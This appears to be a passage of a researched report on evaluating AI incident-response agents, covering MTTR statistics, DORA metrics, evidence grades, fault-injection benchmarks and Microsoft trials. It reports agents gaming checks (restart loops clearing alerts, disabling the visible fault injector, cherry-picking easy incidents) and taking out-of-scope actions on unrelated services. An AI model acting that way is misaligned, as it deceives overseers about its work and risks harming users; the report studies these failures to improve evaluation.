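*Measuring Incident Duration* uses simulations to estimate how many incidents are needed to detect a reduction in their duration. It assumes durations are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The simulated incidents have a median of 70 minutes, and 5% last more than nine hours. The analysis compares geometric means, which are found by averaging the logarithms and converting the result back into minutes. Very long outages influence these less than they influence ordinary means. A run succeeds if the group with shortened incidents has the lower geometric mean and the difference is statistically significant.

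| True reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | Runs that detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

The analysis assumes that one organisation has about 100 incidents a year. At that rate, a team would need 40 years of records before the change and 40 years after it to detect a 10% improvement reliably. It could detect a 50% reduction with one year of records on each side, but the estimate would still be rough. In half of the simulated comparisons, the measured reduction was below 44% or above 56%.

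Comparisons are harder at a real company than in a simulation, because the company can't hold everything else constant. In the year after a team adopts an agent, it may also hire engineers, retire an unreliable service or improve its alarms. Counting trivial alerts as incidents lowers the geometric mean too. In the ten-outage example, including the 40 trivial alerts would cut it from 34 minutes to about 3.5.

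### DORA's narrower measure

DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams about how they work, used MTTR from its first study in 2014. In 2023 it replaced MTTR with "failed deployment recovery time". *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that the old definition mixed failures caused by a software change with those caused by outside events, such as a data centre outage. The new measure covers only the time needed to restore service after a change to production damages it.

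The shop's outage would count under this definition if the team treats a change to the pool size as a deployment. A power failure would not count, so even an agent that was excellent at moving traffic away from a failed data centre would not improve its owner's DORA figure by doing so.

DORA now uses five measures together. Besides recovery time, *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) lists how often a team deploys, how long a committed change takes to reach production, what share of deployments need immediate intervention, and what share are unplanned responses to a production incident. The last two could show that an agent works fast but breaks things. But they might miss this if the agent sends commands directly to the running system and the team counts only changes that go through the deployment pipeline.

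The survey answers are also coarse. According to *Measuring Incident Duration*, the choices for recovery time in 2024 were an hour, a day, a week, a month, six months and a year. These answers can separate strong organisations from weak ones when thousands of people respond, but they cannot show that an agent cut a typical outage from 50 minutes to 20.

Companies also use "recovery time" for recovery from failed automated build and test workflows, which users may never notice, rather than from outages. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, cites an average recovery time of 72 minutes from a 2026 report by CircleCI, whose software runs such workflows. The figure is based on 28 million workflow runs.

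### The case for keeping MTTR

The best argument for MTTR is that it helps to determine how much of the time a service works. A passage from Google's handbook on site reliability engineering, in O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, describes reliability as a function of mean time to failure (MTTF) and mean time to repair. The usual formula for availability is:

availability = MTTF ÷ (MTTF + MTTR)

A service that runs for 999 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair is available 99.9% of the time. Cutting the repair to half an hour raises availability to 99.95%, about the same gain as doubling the time between failures.

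MTTR is a sound way to describe past downtime, as long as the number of incidents appears next to it, because multiplying the two gives the total downtime. In the ten-outage example, the total is 10 × 76 = 760 minutes. The median is the wrong average for this purpose, since ten times the median is only 200 minutes, which leaves out almost three quarters of the downtime. The simulations are a reason not to treat a fall in MTTR as proof that a new tool worked, but they don't count against using it to describe past downtime.

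Durations can also help a company decide what to buy. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* presents a case study of Microsoft Azure using incident data to choose where to invest in reliability. If most of a company's downtime passes before anyone notices the fault, for example, better alarms would probably help more than an agent that speeds up diagnosis.

*Measuring Incident Duration* recommends dropping MTTR but keeping durations for comparisons among many organisations, partly because they reflect what users experience. In their talk *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, Datadog engineers de Vesine and Luck warn that MTTR and raw incident counts create perverse incentives. They add that engineers cannot simply tell managers to stop measuring, and have to offer something better.

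A team that keeps using MTTR can make it harder to misread. Rootly's *Incident response metrics*, a guide from a company that sells incident software, recommends fixing the start and end points, reporting each severity level separately, excluding duplicates and false alarms, counting a reopened incident once, and publishing the median and the 90th percentile. Under these rules, the ten-outage team could not lower its MTTR with 40 false alarms, but it would still look worse after preventing its eight short outages.

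### Five grades of evidence

Repair times measured on a test system can show little about production, even when the timing is accurate. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by where and how researchers obtained it.

| Grade | Type of evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0, concept | A design or proposal without a test | That the design is feasible |
| E1, benchmark | Tests on public or constructed data, including injected faults | How accurate systems are compared with one another, but not how they handle natural failures |
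| E2, production replay | Tests on records of real incidents | Performance on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3, deployment or user study | Use by engineers, or a trial on live incidents in which the system changes nothing | That people use it, but not that outcomes improve |
| E4, controlled outcome | A comparison in production, planned in advance, that measures recovery and harmful side effects | Whether outcomes improve |

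A grade applies only to the part of a system that the researchers evaluated. If a tool collects data in production but researchers have tested its diagnoses only on old incidents, the deployment does not raise the grade for the diagnoses. A capable agent can also have a low grade, because the grade depends on how researchers tested the agent and not on its abilities.

Twelve of the 22 language-model systems in the survey have some E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. The two systems that can make changes, Nissist and STRATUS, act on their own within limits. Nissist carries out the troubleshooting-guide steps that its software supports and leaves the rest to an engineer. Its E3 evidence comes from a user study. STRATUS makes repairs and can undo them, but its evidence comes from benchmarks and is rated E1.

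The survey found no research evaluation in which any of the 22 systems carried out changes that a person had approved. Customers are most likely to use agents this way, since AWS's agent requires approval and Microsoft recommends it for production incidents. The survey excluded claims that appeared only in marketing, and its search for papers ended in August 2026. Vendors may have better evidence that they haven't published.

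Zhao and colleagues found E4 evidence for only one system, Narya, which is older and doesn't use a language model. Narya predicts failures and chooses from a small set of actions to protect virtual machines before the failures happen. Its developers were able to measure results in production over fifteen months because there were few possible actions and the outcome was easy to observe. MTTR would have been a poor measure of Narya's success because it leaves out failures that were prevented.

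### What a convincing study would measure

A convincing study of an operations agent would need a fair comparison group. Chen and colleagues found that engineers ended incidents faster when a monitor had reported them or a troubleshooting guide existed. A sensible team would give those incidents to its agent first, which would make the agent look fast compared with engineers handling everything else. Researchers could avoid this by randomly choosing which eligible incidents the agent takes part in.

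The main outcome should be total harm to users. Assuming steady traffic and a 99.9% availability target over thirty days, a complete outage of 20 minutes uses 46% of the error budget, while a 300-minute outage that affects one request in a hundred uses only 7%. The second outage still adds fifteen times as much to MTTR, because MTTR counts only duration.

The study would also have to count outages that the agent causes. Suppose an agent halves the length of the eight short outages in the earlier example but makes one bad change that takes the service down for 100 minutes. Users are worse off, because total downtime rises from 760 minutes to 780. But MTTR falls from 76 minutes to 71, because the total is divided by eleven incidents instead of ten, and the median falls from 20 minutes to 10.

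Mean time to resolution can be low even when the same fault keeps returning. An agent that restarted a leaking payment service every few days would record many quick repairs without removing the faulty release that caused the leak. Researchers could check whether the same fault returned within, say, a month, and count the whole series as one unresolved problem.

Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting how many incidents an agent was eligible to handle as well as how many it attempted. Otherwise, an agent can improve its success rate by choosing easy cases or passing difficult ones to engineers. They also recommend counting unauthorised actions, rollbacks and the times a person had to take over. Nash suggests recording how many people and teams worked on each incident and whether anyone was paged overnight, which would show whether a faster repair required more effort from engineers.

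Serious damage may be rare, so a study would need to cover many changes to rule it out. If an agent makes 100 changes without causing an outage, the true outage rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 changes a year would cause about 30 outages.

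## Tests on live systems with deliberately injected faults

An agent can make hundreds of changes to a test system without harming customers, so researchers build small online services, break them on purpose (fault injection) and let agents try to repair them.

### How an injected-fault test works

A researcher could recreate the online shop's outage as a test by running the order service on spare machines, sending it artificial orders, and cutting the connection pool from 20 to 5. The agent would get the monitoring data and permission to run commands. Once it reported that it had finished, a program would check whether orders were going through again.

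*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 problems of this kind. In each one, an application such as a hotel booking site or a train ticket service runs on Kubernetes with simulated customer traffic. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces, and can run any command in Kubernetes's command-line tool.

The first of the agent's two submissions is a written diagnosis, which a language model marks by answering nine yes-or-no questions. The questions cover whether the agent found the right component, described the fault correctly and judged its extent. A diagnosis passes if at least seven of the answers are yes. A human expert who marked 100 of the diagnoses agreed with the model on 95 of them.

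The agent declares its repair complete in the second submission. A program specific to that problem then checks that the fault is gone and that the system is healthy, including whether users' requests succeed. Either check alone could pass before the repair is complete. In the shop, a quick test of orders might pass just after a restart even though the pool size is still 5, and a test of the pool size would pass minutes before the queues cleared.

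### Earlier benchmarks and the restart loophole

Two benchmarks from 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, established this way of testing agents. AIOpsLab split each failure into detection, localisation, diagnosis and mitigation tasks, and scored each one independently. ITBench was harder for the models of its time. Agents resolved only 11.4% of its reliability scenarios (Jha, *ITBench*).

Both benchmarks had loopholes. According to Clark and colleagues, a simple loop that kept restarting programs could pass 8 of 18 ITBench mitigation problems, because restarting them cleared the alert without fixing the fault. In both, the tool that caused the fault also ran as a visible program, so an agent could find it and switch it off.

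Some tests had no real defect to repair. Chaos engineering tools create symptoms directly, for example by dropping network traffic, and the symptoms end only when the tool is stopped. SREGym hides its injection tools from the agent and plants defects that the agent can correct, such as a wrong port number or a missing setting.

### SREGym's main results

Clark and colleagues tested STRATUS, a research agent that some of SREGym's creators helped to build, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent tried every problem three times on a quiet system and three times with noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as another program restarting.

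| Agent and model | Noise | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| | Yes | 62.6% | 76.3% | 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| | Yes | 51.5% | 61.1% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| | Yes | 59.3% | 61.9% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | No | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |
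| | Yes | 38.1% | 41.9% | 26.7% |

Across all conditions, diagnosis succeeded in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs and repair in 40.4% to 78.5%. The choice of model made a large difference. STRATUS's repair rate on a quiet system fell by almost half when it used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

All of these models are now some months old, and current models may well score higher. The version of GPT-5.4 that Clark and colleagues used dates from March 2026. Vendors have begun to use the SREGym benchmark too, and the October 2026 announcements of two commercial products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, both include results from it.

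Noise lowered the diagnosis rate for all four pairings of agent and model. It barely changed the repair rate for three of them, but lowered it by 17 percentage points for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, partly because that agent often ran out of time.

Clark and colleagues traced many wrong diagnoses to the agents' tendency to stop at the first plausible abnormality they found. In one problem, the front page of an online shop was missing a setting. STRATUS blamed another service that had a low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the tracing system. Neither agent inspected the front page in any run.

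Agents sometimes held on to a wrong explanation even after seeing evidence against it. In another problem, a service kept crashing because its database had the wrong password. The agents could see that the network connection worked but the database login failed, which suggests a password problem, but they often blamed a memory shortage. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times before settling on a memory shortage.

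None of the three agents had software like Diviner's to make them check rival explanations against the evidence.

### Failures unlike those in older tests

SREGym includes 34 problems taken directly from AIOpsLab and ITBench. Another 43 are new but resemble the old ones, and 13 involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lacked, including disk errors and several faults at once. The table shows how often each agent both diagnosed and repaired the failure on a quiet system.

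| Agent and model | Problems from older benchmarks | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% |

Claude Code's drop came entirely from diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed only 38.5% of the new kinds of failure, but it repaired 74.4% of them, slightly more than the 71.6% it repaired among the old problems. STRATUS and Codex got worse at both diagnosis and repair.

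Thirteen problems are too few for precise figures. Claude Code succeeded at both tasks in 11 of 39 runs without noise and in 19 of 39 with it. Noise should not make a failure easier to diagnose, so much of that gap is probably chance. The drop from the older problems is less likely to be chance, because it is larger and appears in all three rows of the table.

In the disk problem, the storage under a database returned occasional read errors. Three agents attempted the problem, in nine runs in total, and never found the cause. They blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or an application's poor error handling. STRATUS and Claude Code never proposed reading the disk's health records, a standard step for an engineer who sees such errors.

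A second group of new problems involves metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the event that overloaded it has passed. In one problem, a booking service is set to abandon any internal request that takes longer than 50 milliseconds and to retry it up to 30 times. The service handles 3,000 requests a second until a brief shortage of processor time delays replies. Late replies trigger retries, which delay more replies, so the overload continues after the shortage ends.

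These failures have two combined causes, a setting that multiplies the load and a resource limit too low to handle the increase. Agents usually found the setting, which is visible in traces, but almost never found the limit, which produces no error message. No agent explained how the two interact, although some ended the overload by correcting the setting and restarting the services.

In one run, the agent wrongly blamed a delay between two services on a network rule. It then proposed repairs to the rule, which did not exist, and never restarted the overloaded programs.

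### Repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis

An agent can repair a fault without diagnosing it correctly. In SREGym, agents repaired the failure in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent, model and noise, and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one.

In the results table, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the failure in 78.5% of runs on a quiet system, but both repaired and correctly diagnosed it in only 54.8%. It therefore made 30% of its successful repairs without a correct diagnosis. The same calculation gives 20% for Claude Code, 16% for Codex and 32% for STRATUS with Kimi K2.5.

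Clark and colleagues saw this happen in two ways. An agent might recognise a symptom and apply a remedy that often works, or it might notice that the failure had continued after its first repair, form a new explanation and try again. The benchmark did not alert agents to a wrong diagnosis, so those that corrected themselves did so by watching the system.

Repeated repair attempts look better in a test than they would in production. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis on a quiet system, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. In a real outage, each extra attempt changes a system that customers are using. STRATUS can undo failed attempts, which limits the damage, but other agents may leave theirs in place.

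The agents ran an average of 19 to 28 read-only commands before making their first change. Claude Code and Codex then relied heavily on restarts, while STRATUS more often edited settings.

### SRE-Marathon's continuous stream of faults

In SREGym, an agent does not have to detect that something is wrong, and it can work on that problem alone. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that removes both advantages. It injects about 60 faults into an application over an hour, then monitors the application for another half hour. On average, about six faults are active at once, with a peak of ten or eleven.

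Every two minutes, the software gives the agent a turn of at most 110 seconds. The agent receives all the alerts so far and any notes it kept from earlier turns. It has to group related alerts, find the cause and make a repair. Many of the faults come from changes to code or configuration that have passed their tests and gone through the release pipeline, so rolling back the change is often the right repair.

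Each fault stays active for four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removes it. A repair counts only if the agent makes it before then and the service stays healthy.

An agent earns a third of a point for each stage it completes, in order: linking a fault to the right alerts, naming the responsible service and the faulty item in it, and repairing the fault. The overall score is

score = 100 × total points ÷ number of faults

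and attempting a forbidden operation, such as reading stored passwords, halves it. An agent that diagnosed every fault and repaired none would score 66.7, so a respectable score does not imply that an agent can repair anything.

Tian and colleagues compared ten methods. Nine used language models, and each of those ran with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. The tenth, Runbook, instead looked up each alert in a fixed table and ran the listed action: roll back for errors and slow responses, add copies for heavy load, and restart for most other problems. The table below shows selected results, averaged over one run on each of three applications.

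| Method | Model | Score | Faults repaired while active | Harm to users, compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 1.7% | 92.1% |
| Runbook | None | 33.5 | 2.4% | 111.0% |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.3 | 1.7% | 84.5% |
| ORBIT | Kimi K2.5 | 25.6 | 0% | 92.8% |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 0% | 150.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.4 | 2.3% | 85.6% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3 | 0% | 80.7% |
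| Codex | Kimi K2.5 | 8.1 | 1.1% | 131.7% |

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, and Runbook had the highest rate. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, and it did so three times in six runs.

Much of Keep-agent's lead also came from rules. It groups alerts with Keep, an open-source tool that follows fixed rules, and calls a language model once per turn to diagnose and plan. The RAG method uses the same prompt, data and plan format but has the model group the alerts. With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent linked 77.5% of faults to the right alerts, while RAG linked 42.6%. Since the methods are otherwise identical, this is fairly good evidence that fixed rules grouped alerts better than the model did under these conditions.

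### Why so few repairs worked

Agents usually acted on a broken service but chose the wrong remedy. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions in its three runs with Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them targeted services with active faults that were never repaired.

Others found the right remedy too late. In two runs, a release pointed to a faulty software image, and the fix was to roll it back. In one, Keep-agent rolled back the release three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered five minutes later. In the other, Claude Code found the right service but first tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It rolled back the release two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which left too little time for the service to recover.

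As faults accumulated, most agents wrote more reports without making more repairs. ReAct's reporting calls rose from about 4 per turn to more than 35. When running on Kimi K2.5, ORBIT, an agent that Tian and colleagues built for this benchmark, never changed anything and earned its whole score by grouping alerts.

### Whether the agents helped users

Tian and colleagues also measured harm to users by counting requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds. They expressed each count as a percentage of the count from a run with the same faults and no agent. RAG with Kimi K2.5 reached 150.5%, meaning that users had about 50% more failed or slow requests than they would have had without the agent.

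Six of the ten methods increased harm when they used Kimi K2.5 or no model: RAG, COCA, Codex, OpsMem, Runbook and Claude Code. The five of these that use a model all reduced harm with GPT-5.6 Luna. But harm with ReAct rose from 86.9% with Kimi K2.5 to 100.8% with Luna.

These percentages are imprecise. ORBIT changed nothing with Kimi K2.5, so its level should have been 100%, but it was 92.8%. Differences of about seven points can therefore arise without an agent changing anything. OpsMem took only five actions in three runs, but its level was 124.3%, which could reflect one bad change or chance. RAG's result is harder to explain by chance, though it also comes from only three runs.

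Some agents also changed parts of the system that the incident could not have affected, which the benchmark counts as out-of-scope actions. These made up 21.7% of ReAct's interventions with Kimi K2.5 and 34.9% with Luna. For Codex, the share was 17.1% with Kimi K2.5 and 10.4% with Luna. Claude Code took no out-of-scope actions with either model. No agent attempted any of the forbidden operations, which include deleting the whole test environment.

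An out-of-scope action does not always cause harm. If an agent restarts a healthy service that has spare copies, customers may not notice. But an engineer who approved work on the order service would not expect the agent to restart stock control, and in a real company another team might be changing it.

### Cheap models, short turns and heavy load

The repair rate in SRE-Marathon would be a poor forecast for production. Tian and colleagues chose two inexpensive models, and acknowledge that neither is the most capable available. They also kept the cost of each run below $8, and a company would probably spend more than that on a serious outage.

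The time limits were also tight. In SREGym, the fastest agent, Codex, took an average of 376 seconds per problem, which is longer than three full turns in SRE-Marathon. An agent there had at most two turns to fix a fault that lasted four minutes, while several other faults also needed attention. Real faults seldom disappear on a schedule, and a repair that takes twenty minutes is still useful.

These restrictions put the language models at a disadvantage but not Runbook, which spends no money or time on reasoning. Its second place shows that simple rules can beat cheap models when time is short. A stronger model with more time might beat Runbook.

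Heavy load also accounts for part of the result. Tian and colleagues tested ReAct in shorter runs in which the faults stayed active until the end.

| Faults in the run | Repaired | Completed all three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

ReAct's repair rate fell from half to almost zero as the number of faults rose, while its score fell by only a third. The short tests also differed in other ways, such as how long agents had to make a repair, so the number of faults was not the only cause of the decline.

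Small differences in rank mean little, because ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 under three different random schedules on the same application. An agent also gets no credit for a correct diagnosis unless it uses one of the names on the benchmark's list.

### Two ways to time a repair

SREGym and SRE-Marathon both report how long agents took, but their figures are not comparable. SREGym limits each run to 30 minutes and averages the times of all runs, counting those that time out as the full 30 minutes. SRE-Marathon reports the median time from the injection of a fault to its verified repair, using only the faults that the agent repaired.

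Measuring repair time only over successful repairs can make an unreliable agent look fast. Suppose an agent repairs one fault in ten, in five minutes, and works on the other nine until a 30-minute limit. Its median over successful repairs is five minutes, but its mean with failures counted at the limit is (5 + 9 × 30) ÷ 10 = 27.5 minutes.

In SRE-Marathon, ReAct's median repair time of 709 seconds with Kimi K2.5 is based on a single repair. The shortest median, 411 seconds for Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, is based on about four repairs. Most faults disappeared within twelve minutes, so slow repairs were also unlikely to be counted.

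SREGym's rule is better, but it can still make an agent that gives up early look fast. Codex failed to repair the system in 36.3% of its runs without noise. If each failed run had counted as 1,800 seconds, its average would have been at least 653 seconds. The actual average was 376 seconds, so Codex must have submitted many failed repairs well before the limit. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 took about twice as long, averaging 771 seconds, but repaired 15 percentage points more of the failures.

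### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can also name the correct cause without checking it. In the shop, an agent might correctly blame the connection pool because small pools are a common problem, without measuring how long requests wait for a connection. If the database had been slow instead, the same guess would have led to the wrong repair.

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They injected faults into a real Kubernetes system, confirmed that each one caused the expected failure, and recorded what the diagnostic tools returned. Agents then investigated the recordings, which cover 754 cases. For each case, the researchers listed the facts an agent would need to establish to justify its conclusion, but allowed it to gather them in different orders.

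GPT-5, a model from 2025, gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. The best of the eleven models diagnosed 78% and 68% of the cases correctly, so at least two in five of GPT-5's correct diagnoses had incomplete evidence.

Researchers disagree about whether to test agents on recordings. Wang and colleagues point out that the same injected fault can be mild in one live run and severe in the next, so two agents may not face the same test. Clark and colleagues object that a recording leaves out much of the skill of troubleshooting, because the agent can't act on the system and see how it responds. Recordings seem better for comparing diagnoses, but testing a repair requires a live system.

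The first version of OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark of stored monitoring data, marked only the final answer. Like Cloud-OpsBench, the second version also marks the steps between cause and symptom. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that this showed many correct answers had no proper grounding. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports rates of 76.0% for naming a correct service and 61.5% for following a verified path from it to the symptoms. ORCA-bench, a 2026 test of readiness for on-call work, also has agents investigate a recorded period instead of a system they can repair.

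The most recent scores come from Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a version of ITBench launched in May that tests diagnosis on 59 recorded incidents. A model scores zero on an incident if it misses any true cause. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its listed causes that are true, so a model that lists the only true cause and one false cause scores 50%.

Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 47%. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6%. The top score rose about nine percentage points in six months. These scores are not comparable with the 11.4% from 2025, because the original benchmark required agents to resolve incidents and ITBench-AA does not.

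Longer investigations did not produce better answers in the May results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored about 46%. Models that investigated longer tended to add false causes, some of which were traces of the fault-injection mechanism. Production systems contain no such traces, so this particular mistake would not occur there.

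### What injected faults cannot show

Natural failures may differ from injected ones, which is why Zhao and colleagues give these tests only their E1 grade. Researchers choose faults they can create, detect and reverse. SRE-Marathon, for example, accepted a faulty code or configuration change only if it produced frequent errors or a restart within five minutes. The payment service's leak, which might take hours to fill the memory, could fail to meet that requirement.

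Simple faults may also make agents look better than they are. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) examined popular public benchmarks and concluded that their simplicity may inflate the scores of diagnostic methods. Its harder benchmark contains 1,430 validated failures from 9,152 fault injections.

The test applications are small. The largest in SREGym has about 40 services, while companies such as Netflix and Uber run thousands, so their systems have many more places to look for a fault and many more ways for a repair to cause damage elsewhere. The applications are also public, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have seen the code during training. That would help it in these tests but not on a company's private system.

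In production, a security team may have blocked a connection on purpose, or an engineer may be halfway through a migration. A test cluster has no such people, so the tests don't show whether an agent would ask them before making a change. The tests also can't show how often an agent would cause an outage in production, because that depends on which faults occur and how often, and researchers decide both in the tests.

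Clark and colleagues consider a high SREGym score necessary but not sufficient for giving an agent access to production. Neither SREGym nor SRE-Marathon tested engineers on the same faults, so an agent that repaired three quarters of them might be better or worse than the person it would assist.

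## Trials with engineers and records from live operation

Microsoft has run several randomised trials of its AI assistants with IT professionals. Random assignment means that a clear difference between people with and without the assistant is probably due to the assistant, but these trials used invented problems. Records from live operation cover real incidents, but engineers or alarms decided when the AI took part, and the incidents it joined may have been easier than the rest. In nearly all of this evidence, the AI only gave advice and a person made any changes.

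### Randomised trials with IT administrators

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) tested Security Copilot, a Microsoft assistant that answers questions about an organisation's accounts, devices and security settings. They recruited freelancers through Upwork, an online job market, and gave a random half access to the assistant. Both groups could search the web and use other AI tools. The results cover 181 people.

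The participants investigated a simulated small organisation. They had to work out why users could not sign in, how a device policy would affect people, and which policy was causing trouble on a particular device. Bono and Xu chose the problems, and the participants had read-only access, so they could not repair anything.

The Copilot group scored 6.97 points out of 11, 34.5% more than the control group's 5.18. Bono and Xu adjusted the time comparison for accuracy because people who give up on hard questions finish early. From how time rose with accuracy in the control group, they estimated that this group would have needed 63.1 minutes to match the Copilot group's score. The Copilot group took 44.3 minutes, 29.8% less.

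| Type of question | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without, at the same accuracy | Accuracy with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 17.0 | 43.8 | 146% higher |
| Select all that apply | 15.3 | 20.1 | 22% higher |
| Multiple choice | 12.0 | 9.6 | 12% higher, possibly by chance |

Copilot helped most when people had to search several sources and write up what they found. It slowed them down on multiple-choice questions, partly because Copilot takes longer to respond than an ordinary web page. When Bono and Xu excluded the first of these questions, which people answered while still learning to use the tool, the remaining difference in time could have been due to chance. An on-call engineer who already knows which graph to open may likewise gain little from asking an assistant.

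About half the participants had less than a year's experience of managing devices, and none of them had seen the simulated organisation before. An engineer who has run the same payment service for three years spends less time finding things, so the saving could well be smaller for that engineer. Bono and Xu found no statistically significant difference between more and less experienced participants, but their groups were too small to rule out a difference.

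The task in a newer trial is closer to changing a configuration. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) studied conditional access policies, which control who may sign in to which application and under what conditions. A mistake in one of these policies can lock staff out or let an attacker in. Microsoft's agent reviews an organisation's policies and suggests changes. The 162 participants were again freelancers working with read access in a simulated organisation, but 129 had more than three years' experience in the field.

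| Task | Score without the agent | Score with the agent | Time saved at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two overlapping policies | 0.44 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Find which recommended policies are missing | 0.15 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Plan the gradual introduction of a policy | 0.72 | 0.85 | 37% |
| Bring new users under existing policies | 0.49 | 0.76 | 45% |
| All four tasks, out of 4 | 1.80 | 2.66 | 43% |

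The control group took 61.9 minutes and the agent group 40.4, a difference of 35%. Adjusting for accuracy raises the difference to 43%, because the control group would have needed an estimated 71 minutes or so to match the agent group's accuracy. That estimate assumes that extra time would have made anyone more accurate to the same degree as the slower people in the control group, but those people may have been more accurate because they were more careful.

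Participants still got many answers wrong with the agent's help. The agent group scored 0.46 on identifying missing policies, where 1 means naming every missing policy and no others. Planning for rollback counted for at most 5% of the marks on the introduction plan, so a high score there is weak evidence that a participant could have undone a bad policy. The agent can also create policies itself in "report-only" mode for an administrator to review, but the trial tested only its suggestions.

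The third trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), gave security analysts an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent were 77% more accurate and found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Part of the gain in speed came from the agent putting likely attacks at the front of the queue, which helps analysts find more attacks per minute without necessarily getting through the whole queue any faster.

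Microsoft employees ran all three trials on Microsoft products. Random assignment makes the results fairly convincing for the tasks they cover, which mostly involve searching unfamiliar records and settings. But the participants had no failing service to restore, no colleagues to coordinate with and no customers waiting. Doing these tasks faster might shorten an outage a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much of the outage engineers spend looking for the cause.

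### Nissist's 20 engineers and five incidents

An, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a trial of Nissist with 20 on-call engineers, some newly hired and some experienced. Nissist takes its steps from troubleshooting guides and records of past incidents, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. It runs some of the steps itself, unlike the assistants in Microsoft's randomised trials.

An and colleagues chose five incidents, and each engineer worked on all five, some with Nissist and the others by hand. Each incident had as many attempts with Nissist as by hand, so neither method was used more often on the harder incidents. The researchers don't say whether they decided at random which engineer used which method on each incident.

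The time to mitigate fell by 98.9% for the simple incidents and 94.9% for the hard ones. A mitigation that took half an hour by hand would then take about 20 seconds for a simple incident and a minute and a half for a hard one. Many real services could not recover that fast. The online shop's queues, for example, take seven and a half minutes to clear after the right repair. The measured time probably covers working through the steps of a guide but not the recovery that follows. In the one case An and colleagues describe in detail, a lost connection between two services, the first steps are to query network data and check whether other clusters have the same problem.

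Nissist may also have been able to look up how engineers had solved the five test incidents. Its knowledge came from guides and past incidents, and An and colleagues do not say whether they first removed the records of the test incidents. Even with this possible advantage, Nissist completed only 77% of the simple cases and 53% of the hard ones without human help.

The trial is reasonable evidence that software can follow a good guide much faster than a person can, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much MTTR would fall at a company, where some incidents have no guide and others have an outdated one.

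### Narya, the one controlled comparison in production

Narya, the older system that protects virtual machines before they fail, is the only one for which Zhao and colleagues found controlled evidence of outcomes in production. It acted by itself on whatever failures it predicted, so nobody picked its cases by hand. The comparison covered fifteen months of live operation, and its design was better than that of any study of a language-model agent so far.

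Narya's results don't transfer easily to language-model agents, though. Narya had only a short list of possible actions, while an agent called to an outage has to find out what is wrong, often from misleading evidence, and can choose from a very large number of commands. Narya shows that a company can run a controlled experiment on automatic changes to production, but not that a language model would choose those changes well.

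### Organisations that adopted Security Copilot

The next best design compares organisations that chose to use an AI assistant with similar organisations that did not. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) uses this design to study security incidents, which are groups of alerts about suspicious activity. It covers 95,522 incidents at 89 organisations that had begun to use Security Copilot and 88 that had not. The study matched the organisations on industry, country, number of Microsoft security product licences and other characteristics.

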